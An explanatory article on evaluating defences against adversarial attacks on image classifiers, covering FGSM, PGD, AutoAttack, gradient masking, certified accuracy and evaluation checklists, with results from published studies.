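# Evaluating partly effective defences against adversarial attacks

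## What are adversarial attacks and defences, and what does it mean for a defence to work in part?

An adversarial attack deliberately alters the input to a machine-learning model, usually by a small amount, so that the model gives a wrong output. An adversarial defence is a change to the model, its training or its input that is meant to keep the output correct under attack. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, because an alteration to an image can be too faint for a person to see. In the best-known case, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the classifier GoogLeNet mislabelled a photograph of a panda after the researchers shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

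Researchers have since proposed many defences, and others have broken most of them soon afterwards, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. When a defence is broken, accuracy under attack often falls to almost nothing. That result alone doesn't show whether the defence had removed some of the harmful alterations or had only made them harder to find. Another defence that removes different alterations might add to the first, but only if the first removed some.

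### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, stored as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a score (a logit) for each class. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Much of the evidence on defences comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as frog and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x has 3,072 entries.

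A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is then minus the logarithm of the probability p(y | x) that the model gives to the correct class y:

L(f(x), y) = −log p(y | x)

A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the image to raise it. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value in the image, that give the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one pass.

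Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why tiny changes are enough. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n inputs with weights of average size m, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then moves by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input still changes by only ε. For 3,072 inputs and an ε of 8/255, the score shifts by about 96m. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by less than 2m if all weights have equal size.

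### Budgets, the adversarial set and robust accuracy

With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck, and the model would be right to answer "truck". Evaluators therefore set a budget, ε, which is the largest perturbation δ that the attacker may add to x, measured in a stated norm. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in L∞ (eight of the 255 brightness steps, about 0.031) and 0.5 in L2. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) also uses these budgets.

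Each budget permits perturbations that the other forbids. The L2 budget permits a change of 0.5 to one colour value, about sixteen times what the L∞ budget permits. But a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A defence can do well under one norm and badly under the other, so a robustness figure means little without its norm. Carlini and colleagues concede that such norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend the limits as well-defined and consider it almost certain that a model that fails within them will also fail under more realistic conditions.

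The adversarial set of an input is the set of all perturbations within the budget that fool the model on that input. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose adversarial set is empty. Computing it exactly is usually intractable for a large network, so evaluators run an attack and count the correctly classified inputs on which it fails. An attack can fail even when the adversarial set is not empty, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true value.

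### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole L∞ budget in one move:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

In FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each colour value by ε in the direction of that sign. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the images that FGSM had altered with an ε of 0.25. The FGSM step is the best possible one for a linear model. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the step, so the best direction at x may be a poor one by the end.

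Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with many short steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It runs as follows:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point xₜ and take a step of size α in the direction g that raises the loss fastest.
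3. If the new point lies outside the budget, move it back to the nearest point inside. This is the projection, Π.
4. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

In one line:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · g)

For L∞, g is the sign of the gradient, and the projection clips every entry of the perturbation to the range [−ε, ε]. For L2, g is the gradient scaled to length one, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. Implementations also keep every colour value between 0 and 1.

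Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. This conjecture holds up less well on unusual networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to exactly zero when the model assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1.

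Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that begins with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls.
- APGD on a loss built from differences between scores, which multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves unchanged. It aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also with nine target classes.
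- Square Attack, a random search that reads the model's scores and needs no gradient, with 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein's results for a network whose layers pass on only their largest values show why they combine the attacks. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 79.28%. FAB left this unchanged, the two APGD attacks reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four together to 18.50%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

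### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute ∇ₓL directly. A black-box attacker has neither, but may query the model and watch how its scores or labels change. They may also try a transfer attack, in which they attack a substitute model and hope the same perturbations fool the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators assume the attacker knows the defence fully, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows its method. A defender may still hold a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as new random numbers drawn for every input.

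Someone who runs PGD with default settings against a new defence has white-box access, but the attack makes no use of how that defence works. To build an adaptive attack, the designer studies the defence and tailors the loss, the gradient computation and the search to it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that nobody can automate this work, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they examined.

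### Four defences

Adversarial training changes the model itself. At each training step the defender attacks the current model and trains it on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum, with θ for the weights and E for the average over the training data:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum runs over all δ within the budget

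The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with FGSM, reducing their MNIST network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, so the gain came from training on worst cases rather than from adding noise. The quality of the training attack also matters a great deal. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD training made networks resistant to PGD, but training on FGSM images at large budgets did not. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) still calls adversarial training the most common defence, and much recent work, including that paper, tries to reduce the computation it needs.

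Three older defences leave the model alone and clean the image before classification.

JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, expresses each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. This rounding may remove faint perturbations. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) used a quality setting of 75 out of 100. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the gain in accuracy from compression mainly to suppressing fine, high-frequency content.

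Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels. For a depth of i bits, *Feature Squeezing* (2017) multiplies each value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number, and divides by 2ⁱ − 1 to restore the original scale. Three bits leave eight levels, about 36 of the original 255 steps apart. Rounding usually removes a shift of 8 steps, but if the shift carries a value across a rounding boundary, rounding enlarges it to about 36. If colour values were spread evenly, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 8 steps could push about 44% of them across a boundary. So there is reason to expect that rounding gives some protection, and that an attacker who knows about it can work around it.

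Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A single heavily altered pixel is rarely the median, so the filter usually removes it. *Feature Squeezing* reports that the method works particularly well against attacks that change only a few pixels. A faint change spread over the whole neighbourhood also shifts the median, so the filter does not remove it.

### Three senses of "weaker attack"

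Reports that a defence "works against weak attacks" can mean quite different things. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) separates the attacker's knowledge, the constraints on the perturbation and the computational effort, and an attack can be weak in any of these respects. Mądry and colleagues' results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, all at an L∞ budget of 8/255, show how much knowledge and effort matter when the budget stays fixed:

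| Attack | Model that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

Every row has the same model and budget, so the adversarial sets are also the same and only the search differs. Someone who ran only the transfer attack in the last row would think the model almost immune.

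A smaller budget, by contrast, shrinks the adversarial set itself. If a model has no adversarial perturbation within 2/255 but has some within 8/255, its resistance at the smaller budget is real. In practice, one test can limit the attacker's budget, effort and knowledge at once, which makes these senses easy to confuse. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that compression often undid much of the damage from small FGSM perturbations but could not undo the damage from larger ones. The small budget may not fully explain this success, because FGSM is also a low-effort attack. The test also compressed images only after the attack, so the attack did not use knowledge of the defence. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case, in which the evaluators of a JPEG defence ran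 their attack on the model without the compression step.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states that if two defences are equally robust, but an attack takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other, the extra time does not make the second more robust. This is clearly right as a statement about the adversarial set. Whether the extra nine seconds help a defender is a separate question about the effort an attack requires.

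### Robust, partly effective, ineffective

The possible verdicts on a defence follow from a comparison of adversarial sets with and without it, for a stated norm and budget.

- A defence is robust on an input if the adversarial set there is empty. No attack within the budget can succeed, however much the attacker knows and however long the search.
- A defence is partly effective if it removes some adversarial perturbations, or pushes them further away, but leaves at least one within the budget around most inputs.
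- A defence is ineffective if it removes none and only hinders the search. Gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to the attacker while the perturbations remain, is the usual way this happens.

An adversarially trained model may be robust on two inputs in five and only partly protected on the rest, but robust accuracy counts only the inputs on which it is robust. Olivier and Raj give the example of a hypothetical defence that eliminates 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every input. Its robust accuracy would be 0%, the same as with no defence. They think such a defence could still be useful where perturbations are harder to craft than on research datasets, or when combined with another defence that eliminates different ones. It would be of little use against a white-box attacker who can use PGD to find one of the remaining perturbations in a few seconds. Both views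 seem correct to the extent that their assumptions about the attacker hold, and the disagreement is no reason not to measure how many perturbations still succeed.

The set of successful perturbations is hard to measure because it lies in a space of 3,072 dimensions and can be far too small for random draws to hit. Olivier and Raj's measure, adversarial sparsity, is how large a randomly placed region of allowed perturbations must be, on average, before it contains a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues relied on accuracy. They judged most of the thirteen defences they tested "ineffective at increasing robustness even partially" because their attacks cut accuracy to that of a baseline model, though they add that the underlying techniques may still have some merit. Equal accuracy shows only that about as many inputs had at least one adversarial perturbation with the defence as with the baseline,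 so the hypothetical 99% defence would also have been judged ineffective by this test.

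## Why can accuracy under one attack not settle whether a defence works?

Accuracy under attack can mislead about a defence even when evaluators make no mistakes in measuring it. Their attack may miss perturbations that would have succeeded, which makes the measured accuracy too high. An attack that missed none would remove this error but would still show only whether each image's adversarial set is empty, not how large the set is.

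### Why a measured accuracy is only an upper bound

Suppose evaluators attack N test images. Let rᵢ be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly and the image's adversarial set is empty, and 0 otherwise. Let aᵢ be 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly after the attack, and 0 otherwise. When rᵢ is 1, no perturbation within the budget can succeed, including the one that the attack produced, so aᵢ must also be 1. When rᵢ is 0, aᵢ can be either. So rᵢ ≤ aᵢ for every image, and

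true robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ rᵢ ≤ (1/N) Σ aᵢ = measured accuracy

Accuracy under one attack is only an upper bound on a defence's true robust accuracy. The gap between the two is the share of images on which the attack failed although a successful perturbation existed, and that share cannot be calculated from the attack's result alone. Combining several attacks, as AutoAttack does, tightens the bound, because the combined accuracy can never be higher than the lowest accuracy under a single attack.

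A successful attack shows that a model is not robust on an image, because anyone can feed the perturbed image to the model and check the answer. A failed attack may mean either that the model is robust on that image or that the attack is too weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare a claim of robustness to a mathematical proof, since it has to rule out every possible adversary. They conclude that evaluators should presume a defence is not robust until shown otherwise. They also planted adversarial perturbations to test whether an evaluation's attack would find them, and the original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test.

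A defence's accuracy under one attack can be far higher than its accuracy under several. In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Mustafa and colleagues trained a network to keep its internal representations of different classes as far apart as possible, and claimed to outperform all existing defences by a large margin. Croce and Hein list the network's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 32.32%. When they ran the four attacks that make up AutoAttack, accuracy was 33.91% under Square Attack, 8.16% under APGD on the cross-entropy loss, 1.13% under APGD on score differences and 0.71% under FAB. The network classified only 0.28% of the images correctly under all four.

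The table gives their results for this defence and four others, each named after the researchers who proposed it. All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, score differences | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
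| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

Evaluators can't rely on one strong attack, because the best choice differs from defence to defence. FAB found more adversarial examples than any other attack against Mustafa and colleagues' defence, but it failed on more than half of the images against Chan and colleagues'. APGD on cross-entropy reduced accuracy almost to zero for Chan and colleagues' defence, but for Pang and colleagues' it left accuracy at 89.48%, about four points below the accuracy on unaltered images. An evaluator who ran only that attack on Pang and colleagues' defence would have reported that the model was nearly immune,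 although a successful perturbation existed for every image.

AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 models without random components. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, it was 3 points. Some decline is normal when the attack improves, so a small one is no reason to distrust a defence. A fall of 30 points means that the original attack missed many adversarial examples.

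### Gradient masking

Many of these misses come from gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three ways a defence's design can deprive an attacker of useful gradients.

Shattered gradients occur when a step of the defence has no derivative or its computed derivative is wrong. The rounding in feature squeezing is a simple example. As a colour value rises, the rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image is then zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. The attacker can still move colour values across the jumps, but the gradient no longer shows which ones to change.

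Numerical error can have the same effect. Croce and Hein demonstrate this with a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly every entry in the gradient of the model's cross-entropy loss rounded to zero, which made PGD ineffective. Croce and Hein then divided all the model's scores by a constant. This does not change which score is highest, so the model classifies every image as before and its adversarial sets stay the same. But PGD now produced a much lower accuracy. On the original model, accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 40.22% under the four attacks together.

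Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, for instance by randomly transforming each image before classifying it. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, but the model classifies the perturbed image under a different draw. A gradient from a single draw is a poor estimate of the direction that works on average across draws.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a computation many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient through such a loop is a product with one factor per pass. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003 and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000, and gradients this small or large are of little use for choosing the attack's next step.

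Athalye and colleagues devised a repair for each type of masked gradient and tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to have white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. The table names each defence after the first author of its paper. ImageNet has larger photographs and many more classes than CIFAR-10. The L2 budgets here are averages per pixel, so they are not comparable with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

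| Defence | Data | Budget | Relies on masked gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | yes | 0% |
| Ma | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | yes | 5% |
| Guo | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | yes | 0% |
| Dhillon | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | yes | 0% |
| Xie | ImageNet | 0.031 (L∞) | yes | 0% |
| Song | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | yes | 9% |
| Samangouei | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | yes | 55% |
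| Mądry | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | no | 47% |
| Na | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L∞) | no | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven gradient-masking defences as completely circumvented and Samangouei's as partly circumvented. They attribute the 55% accuracy that Samangouei's defence keeps under attack to imperfections in practice, which stop the theoretically optimal attack from working. They say the idea behind the defence gives 0% accuracy. The two defences that don't mask gradients are both forms of adversarial training.

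Accuracy of 0% doesn't show that those defences removed no perturbations. A defence can both mask gradients and remove some perturbations. Once the attacker has worked around the masking, accuracy is 0% whether or not the defence also removed any perturbations.

### Networks that learn to mask their gradients

Masking can also arise unintentionally, and the standard example is adversarial training on FGSM images. Adversarial training is supposed to minimise the worst loss within the budget, but FGSM tests only one point, a full step from the image. Training can lower the loss at that point by removing adversarial perturbations, or it can lower it just as much by bending the loss surface near the image, so that the gradient there leads to a harmless point while harmful ones remain elsewhere in the budget.

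A network sometimes shifts abruptly to the second solution partway through training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy on FGSM images stays high or even rises, while accuracy under PGD collapses towards zero. An evaluator who used FGSM for both training and testing would see nothing wrong. Catastrophic overfitting probably also explains why Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training at large budgets gave no resistance to PGD.

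The collapse does not always happen. Olivier and Raj trained two ResNet-18 networks, one with a one-step attack and the other with PGD. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the one-step network kept an accuracy of 40.08% under two versions of APGD, and the PGD network kept 47.19%. So an evaluator cannot tell from the training method alone whether a network's gradients are trustworthy. A weak training attack can also weaken an otherwise sound combination of defences. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

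### When adaptive attacks miss as well

The obvious response to masking is an adaptive attack, which is built around the defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that designers had tested almost no defences this way in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reduced the accuracy of all of them substantially below what their designers had claimed. They dropped no defence after seeing the results. In all but one case, the designers acknowledged that the new attacks worked.

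These attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. The original evaluators had often taken an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence and applied it to their own without considering how to change it. Tramèr and colleagues also trace many failures to the choice of loss. Some losses measure attack success so badly that even a perturbation that maximises them may not fool the model.

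Even an attack that maximises the ordinary cross-entropy loss can choose a perturbation that fails over one that succeeds. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.35 and the next two classes with 0.33 and 0.32. The loss is 1.05, but the model's answer is still correct. Another perturbation leaves the correct class with 0.49 and one wrong class with 0.51. The answer is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.71, so the attack prefers the first perturbation. Maximising the highest wrong score minus the correct score avoids this problem, because that difference is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Better gradients would not have helped, so an attack may still be weak even after an evaluator has ruled out gradient masking.

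These results are several years old and cover defences from 2018 to 2020. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defences that come with proofs, still describes defences without proofs as rarely more than a best response to particular attacks. It bases this on the history of defences and the attacks that beat them, not on new tests. The paper is decent evidence that specialists still expect new defences to fail, but weaker evidence of how often recent evaluations are wrong.

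### One point per image, however many perturbations remain

A perfect attack would always find a successful perturbation when one exists. Accuracy measured under it would equal true robust accuracy, but each image would still count only as 1 or 0.

Suppose an undefended model classifies 100 images correctly, and each image has an adversarial set of the same size. Olivier and Raj's hypothetical 99% defence leaves some successful perturbations in every set, so its robust accuracy is 0%. A defence that empties the sets of ten images and does nothing for the other ninety eliminates only 10% of the successful perturbations, but its robust accuracy is 10%. Olivier and Raj describe accuracy as biased towards defences that are totally effective around some inputs, and against those that are partly effective around all of them.

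The value of the hypothetical defence depends on what the 99% measures, which the thought experiment doesn't specify. If it measures volume, the defence may be weaker than the figure suggests. A region in 3,072 dimensions that shrinks by 0.15% in every direction loses 99% of its volume, because 0.9985 to the power of 3,072 is about 0.01. An attacker guessing at random would need about a hundred times as many guesses as before, but one using PGD might need no more steps, since the region is in the same place and nearly as wide.

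Robust accuracy also has a floor effect. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, an undefended network already has a robust accuracy of 0%, so a defence can raise it only by eliminating every adversarial example within the budget for at least one image. Tramèr and colleagues report in a footnote that most of the thirteen defences gave not even a partial gain over a baseline model, but because of this floor, their finding does not rule out partial effects. Their comparison is still the right one for a security claim at a fixed budget, which is the kind of claim the designers of those defences had made. Testing at smaller budgets, where the baseline's accuracy is above zero, recovers some of the lost information.

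### Certified accuracy has the same limit

Some defences come with a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the model's answer on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers the whole budget. The proof does not depend on any attack, and it may fail for an input whose adversarial set is in fact empty. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound:

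certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured accuracy

Randomised smoothing is a widely applicable way to obtain certificates. The defender adds many samples of random noise with standard deviation σ to an image, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Let p₁ be a lower confidence limit on the frequency of that answer and p₂ an upper limit on the frequency of the runner-up. Cullen and colleagues give the certified L2 radius as

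r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.32. This falls short of the usual L2 budget of 0.5, so the image adds nothing to certified accuracy at that budget, even if it has no adversarial perturbation. With p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.58 and the image counts. The guarantee holds with high probability, because the defender estimates the frequencies from a finite sample, and it applies to the majority vote and not to the underlying network.

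Weak attacks are no longer a problem when the proved lower bound on robust accuracy is close to the upper bound from an attack. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model whose designers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an L∞ budget of 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points, and no future attack can lower the measured accuracy by more than that. The model classified 98.38% of unaltered images correctly, so an attack can succeed on 4% to 5% of images that it otherwise classifies correctly. The two bounds do not show whether successful perturbations of those images are common or rare.

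Olivier and Raj's hypothetical defence would do no better under certification than under attack, because its true robust accuracy is 0% and certified accuracy cannot be higher. A certified radius carries more information than a score of 0 or 1 because it is a distance. But it bounds only the distance to the nearest change of answer and does not indicate how many such changes lie farther away. Cullen and colleagues also reject the idea that the radius measures the effort an attack would take, since an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to guide the search.

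A certificate guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer for all inputs near a given one, but that answer may be wrong. A classifier that gave the same answer to every input would receive a certificate for all of them. When a model is in use, an image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. Benchmarks avoid this problem because the evaluators know the correct labels and count only correct answers.

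### Would an average over many attacks do better?

Olivier and Raj reject using several attacks of different strength to make up for the limited information from one perfect attack. A model that resists FGSM but not PGD might well have fewer adversarial perturbations than one that resists neither, but it might also only be masking its gradients, which can be enough to resist weak attacks.

DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling, Ji and colleagues presented in 2019, illustrates the problem with averaging results across attacks. Its developers reimplemented many published attacks and defences, ranked the defences by their average security against all the attacks, and concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objected that most of them offered 0% robustness to the best attacks then known.

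Several of Carlini's objections to DEEPSEC concern errors that better experiments could fix. DEEPSEC computed the perturbations on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones, which makes every test a transfer attack. Its FGSM fooled an MNIST model on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version reached 66%. It also ran PGD adversarial training on a smaller network than the method requires, for 20 passes through the data instead of 83, and found it less robust than a weaker form of adversarial training. It reported that one attack succeeded less often with an L∞ budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. A competent attack would not do worse with the larger budget, because every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one.

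One of these errors made a weaker attack look stronger. Against PGD adversarial training, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for a one-step attack called LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, its much stronger iterative version. But DEEPSEC had tested each attack only on the adversarial images that had already fooled the undefended model, 134 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. LLC had therefore fooled the defended model with about 52 images, and ILLC with 163.

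Carlini's objection to averaging would apply even if every implementation were perfect. He points out that a DEEPSEC score of 60% robustness describes an attacker who picks a norm at random (L∞ 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0, which counts the altered values, 5%), then picks at random from the attacks studied for that norm, and then fails 60% of the time. No real attacker would do this, because one with several attacks can try them all on the same image and keep whichever works. Carlini therefore insists on the worst case. An average could describe the damage from a population of attackers who use known methods in known proportions and never adapt. But the mix of attacks in a research paper does not provide those proportions, and adding weak attacks to it raises every defence's average without any change to the defences.

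Croce and Hein's results in the first table above show that averaging accuracy over several attacks can rank defences wrongly, even when the attacks are well built and run directly on the defended model. Zhang and Xu's defence has a mean accuracy of 53.7% over the four attacks, compared with 46.7% for Mądry and colleagues'. But when each image has to withstand all four attacks, Zhang and Xu's defence scores 36.45%, below the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues'.

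Average accuracy across the four attacks does not help to identify partly effective defences either. It is 31.3% for Pang and colleagues' defence and 11.0% for Mustafa and colleagues', although almost no image withstood all four attacks under either defence. Almost all of the 20-point difference comes from APGD on the cross-entropy loss, which left accuracy at 89.48% for Pang and colleagues' defence and 8.16% for Mustafa and colleagues', so the difference does not show that the former removed more perturbations. With the loss built from score differences, APGD broke Pang and colleagues' model on every image.

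## How can an evaluator tell a failed attack from a working defence?

When an attack fails, the evaluator can test it on a task with a known correct result. If the attack gets that task wrong, its failure against the defence is no evidence that the defence works. In the simplest tests, the evaluator reruns the attack with different settings. The evaluator can also monitor the attack while it runs, or plant a perturbation and check whether the attack finds it.

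### Results that a sound attack must produce

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluators in 2019. They included an item only if they knew of several broken evaluations whose flaw it would have revealed. Some of the checks follow almost directly from what an attack is:

- An attack with no budget must succeed on every image. The attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class, so a successful perturbation certainly exists.
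- At an L∞ budget of 0.5, accuracy must fall to the level of guessing, because the attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey. On CIFAR-10, with its ten equally common classes, that level is 10%.
- A larger budget must not lower the success rate, as it did for one of the attacks in DEEPSEC.
- An attack with many steps must beat an attack with one. It can correct its direction as the gradient changes, which FGSM cannot do. If it does worse, the step size may be too large.
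- White-box attacks must do at least as well as black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack.

Carlini and colleagues recommend making the last comparison image by image. Suppose a white-box attack breaks 90 of 100 images and a black-box attack breaks 60. The white-box attack does better overall, as expected, but if five of those 60 images are among the ten it missed, it failed on five images where a successful perturbation exists, and those five are worth investigating.

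Other checks rest more on experience. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack had not converged. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one published attack on another defence needed a million. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They also suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. If one succeeds where the main attack failed, the main attack can be improved. If a defence combines protective components with other changes to the model, the evaluator should remove the protective components and attack what is left. If the attack still fails, the cause is something that was not intended as protection.

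By 2022, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted models, had automated one of these comparisons. According to Pintor and colleagues, it flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers the model's accuracy further than AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks do. Croce and Hein's results for the k-winners-take-all network, whose layers pass on only their largest values, would meet this condition. Pintor and colleagues object that black-box attacks such as Square Attack take a lot of computation and find adversarial examples less easily, so the flag can miss flawed evaluations.

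The budget check still exposes faults. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers for voting data and found that APGD's success against one network did not rise steadily with the budget. On two other networks, the attack received gradients of exactly zero because of rounding error, as the models often gave one of their two classes a probability of 1. A modified loss based on score differences overcame this problem.

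Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A completely ineffective defence may satisfy all of them, while some of the strongest defences of the time, such as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, do not. Pintor and colleagues add that researchers had mostly neglected the guidelines because applying them took skill and few tools could automate it.

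### Repairing blocked and noisy gradients

Zero or random gradients cause many failed checks. Two standard repairs, both from earlier work by Athalye and colleagues, fix most of these cases.

Attackers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against a defence with a step that blocks the gradient. If s is that step and f is the rest of the classifier, the model computes f(s(x)). The attacker picks a differentiable function g that gives roughly the same output as s. As Tramèr and colleagues describe it, the attacker runs the model forwards with the real s and replaces s with g only when computing the gradient backwards. If s changes the image little, g can be the identity, g(x) = x. The attacker then takes the gradient of the loss at s(x) and applies it directly to x. This simplest version is also called the straight-through estimator.

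Three-bit feature squeezing shows why such a crude substitute can work. The squeezed levels are about 36 brightness steps apart, and one rounding boundary lies at about 54.6, so a colour value of 50 rounds down to 36. Its true gradient is zero, so PGD never moves it. If a higher rounded value would raise the loss, the straight-through estimator gives PGD a positive gradient, and PGD raises the colour value by, say, two brightness steps at a time. The first two moves, to 52 and 54, don't change the model's output. The third takes the value to 56, which is still within a budget of 8 brightness steps and rounds up to 73.

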